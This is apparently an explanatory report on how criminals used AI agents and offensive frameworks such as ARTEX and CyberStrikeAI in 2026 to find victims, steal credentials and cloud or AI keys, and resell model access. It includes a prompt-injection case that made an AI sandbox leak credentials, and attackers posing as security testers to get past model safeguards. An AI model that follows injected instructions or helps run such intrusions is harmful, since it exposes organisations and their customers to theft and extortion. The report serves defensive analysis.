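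The attacker found targets by watching public logs, where issuers normally record the certificates that websites need for encrypted connections. IntelFusions' *Next.js hackers steal AI and cloud keys from exposed servers* (2026) explains that the attacker's program checked six of these logs every three minutes and tested new sites that used Next.js. Other criminals had already spent months searching for older vulnerable servers, so a new site built with outdated software was a fresh opportunity.

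The attacker made the attempts even cheaper by using some of the stolen cloud accounts to run more scans. Fadilpašić reports that the victims paid for most of the operation. The attacker also used the same tools to look for flaws in other software. This had little success in at least one case, where only 4 of 2,939 servers running WordPress, a program for managing websites, were vulnerable. That rate, 0.14 percent, is close to the Bissa estimate, though this figure counts vulnerable systems rather than break-ins.

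Accounts differ on what AI did in this campaign. CloudSEK calls it both "AI-powered" and "fully automated", but a program can be fully automated without AI. Faisal writes that AI tools tested the stolen secrets, ranked them by estimated value and sorted them without human involvement. Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, also reports that the attackers used AI services to validate and rank the secrets. IntelFusions describes the same testing and ranking but does not say that a model did either.

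A conventional program could do much of this work. It can test a password by trying to log in, and it can rank credentials with a fixed table that puts cloud accounts above test databases. IntelFusions also reports that the attacker tried stolen AI keys at about ten AI companies to see whether they worked. Testing keys this way involves contacting AI services but doesn't require a model to judge anything, and some reports may have confused it with using a model to make judgments. Faisal goes further and credits AI with finding and exploiting targets, but the program he describes for those steps checks logs on a schedule and attacks automatically.

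The evidence of error repair is weaker here than in the Bissa case. Neither Faisal nor IntelFusions describes a model reading a failure and changing the tool. The program did allow for sites that redirect visitors to a login page, so it did not wrongly record them as patched, and this feature could have come from such a repair. But either a person or an agent could have added it, after noticing the missed victims or in anticipation of the problem.

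### Comparing campaigns that used the same flaw

AI can also write the initial attack program. Security Boulevard's *Hackers Use LLM to Create React2Shell Malware* (2026) reports that the security company Darktrace found an attacker who had used a language model to produce a working React2Shell tool and compromised more than 90 systems. Darktrace's researchers argued that AI now lets even low-skilled operators build effective attack tools quickly. The table compares this case with the other four campaigns.

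| Campaign | Source | Systems compromised | Reported role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCPcat | Tech Newsday | Over 59,000 in under 48 hours | None reported |
| Automated credential theft | Cisco Talos | At least 766 | None reported |
| AI-written tool | Security Boulevard | Over 90 | Wrote the attack program |
| Bissa scanner | The DFIR Report | Over 900 | Explained, troubleshot and improved the scanner |
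| React2Keys | CloudSEK | Over 19,000 in ten days | Tested and ranked stolen credentials, according to some accounts |

PCPcat, the largest and fastest campaign, had no reported help from AI, while React2Keys, the smallest, used a program that AI had written. PCPcat compromised servers about 15 times as fast, but it took place in the first month, when far more servers were vulnerable, so the difference does not show that AI slows attackers down. PCPcat does show that criminals could steal credentials on this scale without agents. By the time of React2Keys, they did not need AI to write the exploit either, because hundreds of public code collections contained one, according to ThreatRoundup.

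The time and skill each operator needed would be a better measure of what AI added than the number of compromised servers, but none of these investigations measured that. A person who can repair a scanner in an evening with an agent might otherwise have needed a week or had to hire a programmer, but could have compromised the same number of servers either way.

Other criminals have given AI a supervisory role. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* describes RAGE, a program that scans for exposed services, breaks in and installs software that mines cryptocurrency at the victim's expense. AI appears to have written much of RAGE. While the program runs, it also queries a DeepSeek model for advice to the operator on managing the hijacked machines. SOCRadar's *Chinese Cybercrime Infrastructure* describes an operation that combined React2Shell attacks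 with an agent-based system for organising the work, and immediately tested stolen keys for payment and AI services.

In an alert on 30 November 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reported many incidents involving ready-made agent frameworks for attackers. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) concludes that these frameworks do not change the techniques attackers use or the flaws they target. They let attackers work faster, target more organisations and try a wider variety of routes into each one. Error repair probably contributes to that variety, because an agent can try another route as soon as one fails, whereas a human attacker might give up and move to an easier target.

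## How do agents find new victims and decide which are worth attacking?

Profit-driven criminals can find victims in three main ways. They can search the internet for systems with a known weakness, as the Bissa scanner did. They can look through public material, such as phone apps and published code, for passwords and keys left there by mistake. They can also break into one company and use its access to reach its customers. Criminals did all of this before they had AI, but agents reduce the work each possible victim takes, which can make smaller organisations worth attacking.

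### Searching the internet for weak systems

Attackers can list systems that run a particular program without scanning the whole internet, because commercial search engines already catalogue the machines connected to it. Security teams use the same search engines to find servers their company has forgotten about. One financially motivated criminal gathered a list of 3.4 million systems, according to Ayush Panwar of CloudSEK, who analysed files from a working folder the criminal had left open to anyone on the internet. The files covered about three weeks in July 2026 and included transcripts of sessions with several coding agents, which the criminal directed through Telegram and allowed to act without asking for approval.

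The criminal ran two campaigns at once. The larger one attacked WordPress websites and created a new administrator account on each site it broke into. Panwar found 8,996 compromised sites. He does not say how many systems on the list the program tried, but if it tried them all, the success rate was about 0.26 percent. About half of the compromised servers were in the United States, Germany and France, which he attributes to where WordPress sites are hosted rather than to any preference of the criminal. The criminal had little need to be selective, because he or she also installed cryptocurrency-mining software on hijacked machines, and mining earns money from a computer's processing power no matter who owns it.

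The criminal also searched 6,326 systems this way for a different flaw and found three that looked vulnerable, but failed to break into any of them.

The other campaign went after chosen targets, mostly cryptocurrency exchanges, online services for lending and trading cryptocurrency, and trading bots. Trading bots are programs that buy and sell for their users, and they attract thieves because they hold the keys to the users' wallets. For each target, the criminal gave an agent the same request with a new web address, asking it to map the target's systems, test them for flaws and look for credentials or financial data. On the busiest days the criminal ran dozens of these surveys.

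Panwar counted roughly 34 confirmed breaches in this campaign, relying on stolen data found in the files rather than the criminal's own claims of success. Most of the wallet keys came from an unconnected criminal group, which had set up fake copies of a trading product to trick people into typing in their recovery phrases, the lists of words that restore access to a wallet. The group had left its database open, and the criminal copied 368 people's recovery phrases from it.

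Panwar attributes both campaigns to the agents, but his evidence is stronger for the campaign against chosen targets, because the standard request dealt with one company at a time. An ordinary program, once written, could have carried out the WordPress attacks.

Attackers can also get software that finds targets for them. In November 2026, the FBI warned about ARTEX, a framework that automates several stages of an attack, from finding targets to stealing data. *FBI Says ARTEX AI Tool Helped Hackers Gain Privileged Access* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that it helped attackers gain privileged (administrator-level) access in under three hours.

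### Mining public material for leaked credentials

Suppose the library from the earlier example also offers a phone app that shows members their loans. The app needs a key to read the loans from the library's database, so a hurried programmer writes the key into the app itself. Every phone with the app then holds a copy of the key. Anyone can download the app, convert it back into something close to its original code, and search that code for text that looks like a key. If the key opens the whole database, whoever finds it can read every member's records without exploiting any flaw in the library's servers.

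A working credential is often enough for a serious break-in. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* found that 83 percent of compromises in the second half of 2025 relied on identity compromise, in which an attacker takes over a legitimate account or its credentials. Leaked keys explain only part of that figure, because some of the attackers tricked employees over the phone.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several operators whom the company suspects of being affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. One of them, a French speaker, used ten rented cloud computers to download 1.8 million different Android apps from several app stores, convert them back into code and search the code for credentials. The system posted each credential it verified to a Telegram group, where the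 operator had arranged the findings by more than 100 types of source.

The same operator collected email addresses of organisations on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. This fed a second supply of credentials, made up of stolen tokens for GitHub accounts. Most of the breaches that Anthropic confirmed for this operator used credentials from these two supplies. Anthropic did not say how many working credentials the 1.8 million apps contained.

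With this method, the operator searched for credentials first and could then find out whose they were, so there was no need to choose a particular shop or airline in advance. An organisation, however small or obscure, becomes a target because of its own mistake.

The search needed little AI because the operator used an existing program that recognises credentials in code. AI is more useful once the attacker has a credential for an unfamiliar system. Anthropic describes operators who gave Claude a general goal, such as using a particular organisation's credential or retrieving data from a set of targets. The agent worked out the details, and the operators often did not understand the systems they were stealing from. An unusual setup used to give a small organisation some protection because few criminals would spend a day learning how it worked, but an agent may need only minutes.

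Websites leak credentials too, when their owners leave configuration files where any visitor can open them. *Hackers Impersonate 32 AI Bots to Hunt for Exposed Credentials* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a scanner that looked for these files while posing as 32 different AI crawlers, the programs AI companies use to read the web. This disguise does not require AI, since a program can give any name when it requests a page. GreyNoise's *At The Edge* (2026) reports that a single machine made 24 percent of the attempts to collect one common type of configuration file over ten days in late summer.

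### From one victim to its customers

Many companies now pay a provider to run their software and store their data on its servers, instead of running the software themselves. If 200 libraries use the same provider to manage their loans, an attacker who breaks into the provider may be able to copy the records of all 200. The attacker can identify the libraries from the provider's customer list and doesn't have to test each library's defences.

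Another suspected ShinyHunters affiliate did this to a real software provider. After breaking in, the attackers extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, then copied a store of login sessions containing more than 2,100 sets of tokens for Microsoft's cloud identity service. Such a service issues tokens when someone logs in so that they don't have to enter a password for every page. Anyone who copies the tokens may be able to act as that person until they expire. The sets came from more than 40 corporate tenants, the separate areas that organisations have within a shared cloud service.

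Anthropic reports that AI agents did nearly all of the work and gives a time of about 34 hours, though its wording suggests that this covers only the token theft, not the whole intrusion. The agents probably took many of the 2,100 sets of tokens at once, because the provider kept them together. Anthropic does not say how many tokens still worked or whether the attackers used them to enter the 40 tenants, so the theft may not have led to further break-ins.

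In a different attack on a software provider, the attacker took data belonging to thousands of customer organisations. The attacker got in through a flaw in the provider's website and used Claude to work out how other programs log in and request data through the provider's interfaces. Claude also helped to create access tokens with greater permissions and build tools that exported many customers' data in bulk. Coding agents suit this work because providers usually make such interfaces consistent, so a tool that can export one customer's records can often export another's.

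Stealing customers' data also gives criminals more leverage over a provider. According to Anthropic, they often threaten to leak or sell it along with the provider's own data. Attackers stole more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to increase the pressure. Anthropic did not say whether the company paid.

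One attacker also used bug bounties, the rewards companies pay to people who report security flaws, for income and information. The attacker claimed to have collected legitimate bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had also broken into and extorted. They also appeared to collect published flaw reports to learn about particular targets.

### Repeating one attack across an industry

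Companies may share a supplier, and competitors often use similar technology. A Russian-speaking criminal or group used these connections in attacks on AI companies. Anthropic describes the attacker as financially motivated and says they had previously attacked hotel-booking and financial platforms. In one of those earlier attacks, they stole about 26 gigabytes of data and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it.

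The first AI company the criminal attacked ran an automated sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software or AI systems. The criminal used prompt injection, which is placing text where an AI system will read it to change what the system does. The injected instructions made the sandbox reveal its credentials, including the company's keys for several AI services. The criminal then switched to those keys to continue attacking the company and others at its expense.

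Another campaign attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. The criminal had found one approach that worked and repeated it against all of them, with small changes for each company. An agent saves the most time over a person when making these changes. Finding the approach may take days of experiments, but adapting it means reading about the next company's system, changing a few details and testing the result. A fixed script might fail at the second company if that company's sandbox accepts files in a different format.

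The criminal kept a file for each target that specified what to attack. A program divided the work among several agents, some of which studied the target's systems while others tried to break in. The program retested any access the agents reported, to guard against false reports of success, and added what still worked to a running report before moving to the next target. Anthropic calls this process human-directed, so the agents mainly carried out and adapted the attacks rather than choosing the industry.

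It is unclear how well the campaign worked, because Anthropic gives the number of companies attacked but not the number breached. The criminal's stated goal was to reach an unreleased Claude model, and more than a dozen different attempts all failed.

### Sorting the results: the Recon platform

All of these methods can produce more credentials than a person can check by hand. Google Threat Intelligence Group found a system for managing them, called Recon, on an exposed command-and-control server, which an attacker uses to direct software and hijacked machines. Markovic and CyberInsider both describe its files. Judging by their names, one contained general instructions for agents, another held accumulated knowledge, and a third covered vulnerability research. The server also had folders for the agents' memory and for OpenClaw, the agent software that the Bissa operator used.

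A language model does not remember earlier sessions unless the program around it supplies notes from them, and memory files hold those notes. Suppose an agent discovers on Monday that a cloud service gives the same error message for an expired key and for a valid key with few permissions. If it writes this down, an agent that reads the note on Tuesday can run a second test instead of discarding valid keys. The published descriptions do not show what Recon's memory files contained.

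Soon after Google detected the server, the exposed folder became a working dashboard that could organise, validate and manage more than 23,800 stolen secrets in real time, including API keys for cloud and AI services. An API key lets a program use an online service, often at the key owner's expense. When software tests a key, the service's reply may show which account the key belongs to and what it allows. A person spending one minute on each secret would need almost 400 hours, or about ten weeks of full-time work, to check them all once, and owners could replace many of their keys in that time.

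As with React2Keys, a conventional program could have done much of the checking and sorting. Neither account of Recon specifies which parts its agents did. Trend Micro's *From Stealers to Systems* describes a broader trend towards automating the trade in stolen credentials, including sorting and validation that people once did by hand. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates likewise tested credentials in batches and graded them by resale value before using or selling them.

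Google considers agents that seek out and collect credentials an important change from infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved passwords from the computers they infect. Mitchell quotes Google's description of a move to "offensive agentic harvesting" but does not name the operation it refers to. Markovic includes the same phrase in his account of Recon and reports Google's statement that agents can research vulnerabilities, scan servers and carry out targeted exploits. That statement is about what agents can do, and does not establish that Recon's agents collected all 23,800 secrets themselves.

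Neither Markovic nor CyberInsider identifies Recon's operator or gives a motive. Criminals can sell cloud and AI keys, so a financial motive is plausible. But spies also want access to their targets' cloud accounts, and a state group could use stolen AI keys to hide who was making the requests. Recon is therefore good evidence of how an attacker can use agent software to organise stolen credentials, but weaker evidence about profit-driven crime.

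### When is a victim worth attacking?

For a criminal who wants money, an attack is worth attempting if the chance of success multiplied by the expected gain is greater than the cost:

*p × G > C*

Here *p* is the chance that the attack succeeds. *G* is the average amount the criminal makes from a successful attack, after allowing for victims who refuse to pay and for expenses such as laundering the money. *C* is the cost of one attempt, including labour and computing. A cautious criminal would also include the risk of arrest in *C*.

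As an invented example, suppose a skilled attacker needs 40 hours to study and attack one organisation and values that time at $100 an hour, so each attempt costs $4,000. If one attempt in twenty succeeds (*p* = 5 percent), the attack is profitable only if a success brings in more than $4,000 ÷ 0.05, or $80,000.

Now suppose an agent carries out most of the attack. For each target, the attacker spends $100 on the model and an hour of their own time, also worth $100, so an attempt costs $200. If the chance of success stays the same, a successful attack has to bring in only $4,000 for the attacker to break even. The table shows the average profit or loss per attempt for four imaginary organisations.

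| Invented target | Gain from a success | Average gain per attempt | Result by hand ($4,000) | Result with an agent ($200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large retailer | $500,000 | $25,000 | $21,000 profit | $24,800 profit |
| Mid-sized law firm | $60,000 | $3,000 | $1,000 loss | $2,800 profit |
| Small accounting practice | $10,000 | $500 | $3,500 loss | $300 profit |
| Village library | $1,000 | $50 | $3,950 loss | $150 loss |

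The retailer was already worth attacking, so the agent hardly changes that decision, but it makes the law firm and the accounting practice profitable for the first time. The retailer still earns the attacker far more per hour, so a sensible criminal would start there. Smaller organisations become attractive when the attacker runs out of large ones, finds them too well defended, or can run many agents at once without spending an hour on each target.

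The same calculation explains why criminals value working credentials. If the attacker already has a tested key to the library's database, the chance of success might rise from 5 to 50 percent. The average gain would then be $500, so even the library would be worth attacking for $200. A system that sorts thousands of keys can therefore make a victim profitable even if the attack still costs the same.

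Attacking a provider raises the gain instead. If one company holds 200 such libraries' data, and each library is worth $1,000 to the attacker, a successful break-in brings in $200,000. At a 5 percent chance of success, the average gain is $10,000, which would cover even the $4,000 attack by hand. This assumes that taking each extra library's data costs almost nothing, as it might when an agent has built a bulk export tool.

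Repeating an attack spreads the cost of developing it across more targets. If the first attempt costs $4,000 and an agent can adapt it to 29 similar companies for $200 each, attacking all 30 costs $9,800, or about $327 per company. A criminal who runs the agents on stolen AI keys would pay even less.

If Anthropic is right that one person with AI can now do a team's work, *C* has fallen a lot. But Anthropic did not publish what any of these attacks cost or earned, so the real figures could be far from the invented ones. An agent might also succeed less often than a skilled person, and in the example, attacking the accounting practice stops being profitable if the chance of success falls below 2 percent.

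Criminals can profit even from victims that would never pay a ransom. Gambit Security, a security company, found that AI agents had breached 27 companies and stolen 600,000 credit card records (Ahmed, 2026, *Open-Source AI Agents Breach 27 Companies, Steal 600,000 Credit Card Records*). That averages about 22,000 records per company, though a few large thefts could account for most of them. The agents also installed skimmers on shopping sites, which copy customers' card details as they pay. Even a small shop can therefore keep producing income until someone notices the skimmer.

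Cheaper attacks may reduce what each theft is worth. If many criminals use agents to collect the same kinds of credentials, buyers have more to choose from and can pay less. Trend Micro reports that markets for data stolen by infostealers are already crowded and that resale margins are shrinking. If the gain from the accounting practice fell from $10,000 to $4,000, the criminal would only break even, even if the practice hadn't improved its defences.

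## Where do criminals get the models and the agent software?

An AI agent needs a capable model and a program that connects the model to tools. A criminal can get both legally, because several companies sell access to models online and programmers publish free agent software. Many criminals still steal their model access, because agents are expensive to run for long periods and a provider can trace or close an account they open.

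The expense comes from the agent's cycle of action, result and next action. Providers usually charge by the amount of text a model reads and writes, and at each step the agent's program typically sends the model the record of all the earlier steps. If each step adds 1,000 words, the model reads 1,000 words at the first step and 100,000 at the hundredth. Over 100 steps, it reads:

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,050,000 words.

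The actual bill is lower, because many providers charge less for text the model has just read and because agent programs shorten old records. But running dozens of agents for days still costs far more than asking a chatbot a few questions.

### Ordinary accounts and cheap models

The simplest way to get a model is to open an ordinary account and lie about the work, which succeeds until the provider notices. Some attackers, for example, told Claude they were security testers. In the cyber cases that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, the attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no such misuse of its more powerful Fable and Mythos models.

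Some attackers don't use a leading American model. ARTEX, the framework behind several of the autumn's intrusions, has no model of its own, so its user can choose Claude, OpenAI's GPT models or Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Kimi. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that attackers mostly chose Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. The FBI attributes this to the models' abilities, their relatively low cost and the absence of visible safeguards when a user presents an attack as a security test.

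Criminals in general may choose different models. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that about 80 percent of the ARTEX control pages researchers could classify had a Chinese interface, so many of the users were probably Chinese speakers, who might have preferred a Chinese model anyway. But the FBI's finding shows that attackers can do serious damage without stolen access to Claude or Gemini.

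A few providers offer a small amount of free access. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* gives the example of PROMPTSTEAL, the Russian program that used a model to generate commands. The program used Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and whose free tier requires no credit card. Free access suits a program that occasionally sends a prewritten request, but an agent working for hours would probably use up the allowance quickly.

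### The black market in accounts

Criminals who want a better model for less than the official price can buy access from other criminals. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* found discounts that sometimes reached 70 to 90 percent, at which a $200 subscription would cost $20 to $60. According to Okta, which sells login security, the sellers either signed up for accounts under false pretences or took over other people's accounts.

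Google reported in September that average marketplace prices for AI accounts had more than doubled in 2026, according to SecurityBrief US. Demand for credentials to Gemini, Claude and coding tools such as Cursor Pro and Devin had grown sharply. Meanwhile, resale margins for infostealer data in general were shrinking, which may help explain why criminals now look specifically for AI keys.

The price rise does not by itself show how many more criminals are using AI. Providers may have become faster at closing stolen accounts, making working ones scarcer, or sellers may have offered more of the expensive subscriptions, which would raise the average price. Prices can also rise while accounts remain heavily discounted, as Okta found. For example, an account that sold for 5 percent of the official price in January and 12 percent in September would have more than doubled in price but still be 88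 percent below the official price.

Thieves have responded to the demand for AI access with infostealers that copy coding assistants' configuration files, which may contain API keys in plain text. Infosecurity Magazine reports that TeamPCP, the group that poisoned software packages, also collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals.

### What a stolen key is worth

Anthropic argues that someone who steals an AI key gains "loot", "compute" and "cover" at once. The loot is the key's resale value. Thieves often sell keys through brokers to fraudulent resellers, who use each key until it reaches its spending limit and then switch to another.

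A stolen key lets the thief run a model at the owner's expense. In the invented example from the previous section, an attempt with an agent cost $200, half of it for the model. A stolen key would cut that to $100. At a 5 percent chance of success, the attacker would break even on victims worth $2,000 instead of $4,000. In a real case, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks. During that time they broke into a French retail chain and tested the defences of an online identity service.

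Using a stolen key helps hide the attacker, because the provider's records link the requests to the key's legitimate owner. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking attacker with political rather than financial motives ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen keys. The attacker's software searched public software packages for exposed keys, tested them and switched between them, so that the attack requests mixed with the owners' normal traffic. Cancelling a stolen key is a difficult choice for the provider, because it may shut down a product that the owner's customers depend on.

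A reseller's customers may use up a stolen key within days, which would alert its owner. An attacker who wants the key for cover therefore has a reason to keep it private and use it sparingly.

Thieves can obtain many keys at once from an AI gateway, a program that passes requests from a company's applications to several model providers. Microsoft (2026) investigated the compromise of one such gateway, built with the widely used program LiteLLM. In another intrusion, involving the AI application software RAGFlow, one of the attacker's aims was to intercept new credentials for model providers as the victim configured them. If an owner replaces a stolen key in a system compromised this way, the attacker may get the new key too.

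### Running up a victim's cloud bill

LLMjacking (from "large language model") means using stolen accounts or cloud access to run AI models at the victim's expense. A stolen AI key is enough to do it, but an attacker who gets into a company's cloud can also switch on AI services the company never used.

Google described such a case in September. The attacker had an exposed GitHub personal access token, a credential that a programmer creates so that software can act on their behalf there. Companies often connect GitHub to their cloud so that new code goes live automatically, so whoever controls the code may be able to reach the cloud. Google established that the token let the attacker into the victim's cloud, where the attacker enabled AI services for businesses. According to The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, the attacker also set up high-performance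 computing there and tried to obtain more GPUs, the chips that run most AI models.

A company that doesn't use AI has no AI keys to guard, so it may not think of itself as a target and may not notice an attack until the bill arrives. The attacker's purpose is unclear, since they could have used the computing power for further attacks or resold it.

### The reseller of fake Claude access

Fraudulent resellers typically offer a website or program that passes customers' requests to a model through stolen accounts. Customers pay less than the official price and may not know where the access comes from.

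A group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, which Anthropic calls GTG-50021, cheated its customers as well. It advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also installed a program that stole their Anthropic account credentials, which the group sold to other resellers. The motive was evidently money, which the group could earn from both the fake service and the stolen accounts.

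Anthropic describes a similar scheme in which websites offered discounted access to several companies' models. Visitors downloaded what looked like Claude Code or another popular AI program, but it collected all the credentials on their computer. The program kept running, so if a provider noticed the theft and reset the account, it sent the thief the new session when the victim logged in again, and one download could supply the resellers for months.

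Criminals who buy discounted access can fall for the same trick and get a weaker model than they paid for. They can't easily report this to the police.

### Security-testing software with two kinds of user

Companies have long paid specialists to break into their systems and report what they find, which is known as penetration testing. A tester hired by a city to examine its library's lending website would scan the site, try exploits and check whether any password found there opens other systems. A criminal would take the same steps, but without the city's permission and without reporting the results to it.

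Agent software can't check whether a target's owner has agreed to a test. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) quotes a warning on CyberStrikeAI's download page that told users to test only systems they owned or had explicit authorisation to test, but nothing forces a criminal to comply. The model's provider has much the same problem, because it sees a request for a security test and usually can't ask the target's owner.

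CyberStrikeAI, ARTEX and PentAGI are multi-agent frameworks for this kind of testing. The user only has to describe a goal in ordinary language. This could make frequent testing affordable for organisations that cannot employ a specialist, but it also means criminals don't have to build a framework themselves. The Chinese espionage group that misused Claude Code in 2025 had to develop its own, and Anthropic says anyone who downloads PentAGI now gets much of the same structure.

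Google's warnings changed quickly as these tools spread. In September, it said advanced attackers were beginning to move from simple prompts to agents. *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published on 30 October by Google's threat analysts and Mandiant, advised organisations on how to respond to highly automated intrusions that use ready-made frameworks. On 16 November, Google warned that such frameworks had brought the hacking threat to an "inflection point", according to Geller's *Agentic AI frameworks push hacking threat to ‘inflection point,’ Google warns* (2026).

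### ARTEX

According to the FBI, ARTEX appeared on GitHub in July 2026 and was being used maliciously by August. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, gives August as the release date and reports that criminals and states have used the tool. The developer, whom press reports identify as a Chinese cybersecurity engineer, said it was for authorised tests. On 8 October the developer acknowledged the abuse, denied responsibility for crimes committed with ARTEX and withdrew the code.

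The clearest profit-driven case involves South Korean financial institutions. The FBI describes the attackers as financially motivated and says they stole the personal information of about 67,000 people. The FBI also links ARTEX to an attack affecting customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup, a service that stores spare copies of data, but does not give a motive for that attack.

The scale of the ConnectWise attack is uncertain because two versions of the FBI's alert differ. One says the attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 downstream cloud tenants. The version in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) says it led to "attempted sign-ins" to them, which would mean the attackers may have gotten into only a few.

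ARTEX kept spreading after its code was withdrawn. Researchers at the security company Intezer searched records of the public internet for ARTEX consoles, the web pages from which users control the framework. The Hacker News reports that they found 8,427 consoles between 1 June and 24 November, 90 percent of which first appeared after the withdrawal. New consoles rose from fewer than 10 a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week. An English translation appeared on GitHub the day the original disappeared, and by late November other users had copied it more than 6,900 times.

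The withdrawal may not have caused this growth, because news of the attacks was spreading in the same weeks and potential users could also learn about ARTEX from each warning. The numbers also don't measure how many criminals used it. They include many consoles that belonged to researchers and professional testers, and a console that moved to a new address was counted twice. They leave out consoles behind a firewall, which the search could not detect. Half of the consoles found stayed online for eight days or less, and their users could be people trying out a new tool or attackers who move often.

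### CyberStrikeAI at an internet provider

*Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026) gives Microsoft's account of an intrusion at an unnamed internet provider. The attacker got in through a web application on one of the provider's servers and found the details needed to open its database. About seven minutes after the first command that investigators recovered, the attacker was reading subscriber records. *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that these included names, addresses, phone numbers and the locations of connections.

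Within 13 minutes, the attacker had placed remote-control programs on three more servers. When direct connections from the network to the attacker's own server failed, the attacker found a machine that could connect and routed the traffic through it. Defenders contained the intrusion after a few hours. Microsoft noted that its timings exclude any preparation, so seven minutes is not the attack's full duration.

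The attack is linked to CyberStrikeAI because the attacker's server displayed the framework's console. Microsoft warned that this "doesn't show how each action was performed" or how the attacker and the AI divided the work. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) goes further and says the operation set up the relay autonomously.

The pattern of repairs suggests an agent. After failures, the attacker changed accounts, gave a slow database longer to reply and fixed a program that had misread its input, while other tasks continued in parallel. A skilled person could make any of these corrections but would struggle to make so many at once. ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026) reports that Microsoft saw similar behavior in seven other intrusions, whose victims included a government body, a national rail operator, a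 retailer and two universities.

The attacker's motive is unclear, because fraudsters buy subscriber records but spies can also use them to find out where someone lives. The case is therefore better evidence of what a free framework can do than of how criminals make money with one.

In the month before Microsoft's report, the attacker replaced CyberStrikeAI on the same server with a modified copy of ARTEX. The switch suggests that withdrawing one framework does little to stop an attacker who can download another. CyberStrikeAI's owner, the Chinese security company ThreatBook, withdrew the free version on 26 November, about two months after buying the project. It now offers a closed version only to verified businesses, which lets it turn away suspicious customers. But GitHub users had already made more than 1,300 copies of the free version, and some remain available. On 5 December, the FBI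 widened its warning from ARTEX to all such frameworks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026).

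## Which defences do these operations weaken, and what still works?

The frameworks in the FBI's latest warning mostly use familiar techniques, as CISA concluded in its November alert, so the usual defences remain relevant. But agents work faster, attack more targets and try more variations, which weakens defences that depend on attackers being slow, repetitive or easy to trace to a known source.

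### Blocking hostile addresses

Security companies keep lists of internet addresses that have sent spam, run scans or controlled malware. A firewall, which filters the traffic entering a network, can block connections from these addresses. This works if attackers keep using listed addresses, or if new ones are listed before they do much harm.

Neither condition held in the six-hour campaign, because the traffic came from the hijacked organisation's own addresses, as SiliconANGLE reports. The agents also changed addresses, which defeats a limit on requests per address. If a firewall blocks any address that sends more than 100 requests an hour, an attacker who sends 5,000 an hour from one address is blocked in just over a minute. An attacker who spreads those requests evenly across 100 addresses sends only 50 an hour from each, so none is blocked.

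Attackers can also use every hijacked cloud account to get clean addresses for the next attack, so a faster campaign replaces its blocked addresses faster. Address blocklists still stop cruder traffic, including much of what familiar botnets send, but an address's absence from them is a poor reason to trust it.

### Recognising known tools

Antivirus programs traditionally look for signatures, which are distinctive patterns in the code of known malware. A researcher obtains a sample, writes a signature and sends it to customers. The signature helps only if attackers keep using roughly the same program for a while.

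A model can shorten that period. Google Cloud's *AI risk and resilience* explains that malware such as the experimental PROMPTFLUX can keep changing its signature and behaviour. Criminals can get much of the same benefit by having a coding agent rewrite a program between attacks, as the extortionist in Anthropic's 2025 case did when security software caught the malware.

Rewriting a program does not change what it has to do. A credential stealer must still read stored credentials and get them to the attacker. Security software that watches for those actions can catch a program nobody has seen before, although it may also flag a backup program that reads many files and copies them elsewhere.

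Companies use another kind of signature to check software they install on purpose. A developer adds a digital signature to each release to prove that the file came from its release system and that nobody has altered it since. This protects customers only while the release system is secure. According to MITRE's *TeamPCP* (2026), the criminal group TeamPCP took over the release systems of legitimate projects, so its malicious versions carried genuine signatures.

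### TeamPCP and DUSTMAKER

TeamPCP, which Google tracks as UNC6780, reaches many of its victims through software they already trust. MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues attackers and their techniques, says the group has been active since at least September 2025 and began with ransomware and cryptocurrency theft. MITRE also lists PCPcat as another name for the group and React2Shell among the flaws it exploited. TeamPCP was therefore probably behind the campaign that broke into 59,000 servers in December 2025.

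In early 2026 the group turned to open-source software, whose code anyone can use and often contribute to. According to Otto (2026), in *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged*, the main series of attacks began in late February, when TeamPCP exploited a misconfigured automated process in Trivy, a popular program that checks software for known flaws, and stole an access token. Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, replaced its credentials but missed some. On 19 March the group released a malicious version of Trivy through all the program's distribution channels at once.

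The attack put malware inside thousands of build pipelines, the automated systems that test and assemble companies' software. Thieves target these pipelines because they often hold the credentials for publishing code and changing what runs in a company's cloud. Many of the affected companies had installed the security scanner Trivy to make their software safer.

The stolen credentials helped the group poison more software. Krebs on Security's *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (2026) quotes the journalist Andy Greenberg describing this as a repeating cycle. Suppose the library's programmer also publishes a free component that sends reminders about overdue books. If a poisoned tool on her computer steals her publishing credential, the attacker can release a malicious version of the component in her name. Other libraries install it, and the attacker collects their programmers'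 credentials.

The group also put malicious code into LiteLLM, the AI gateway software, in March. In May, a self-copying program called mini Shai-Hulud inserted credential-stealing code into development tools that programmers download millions of times a week.

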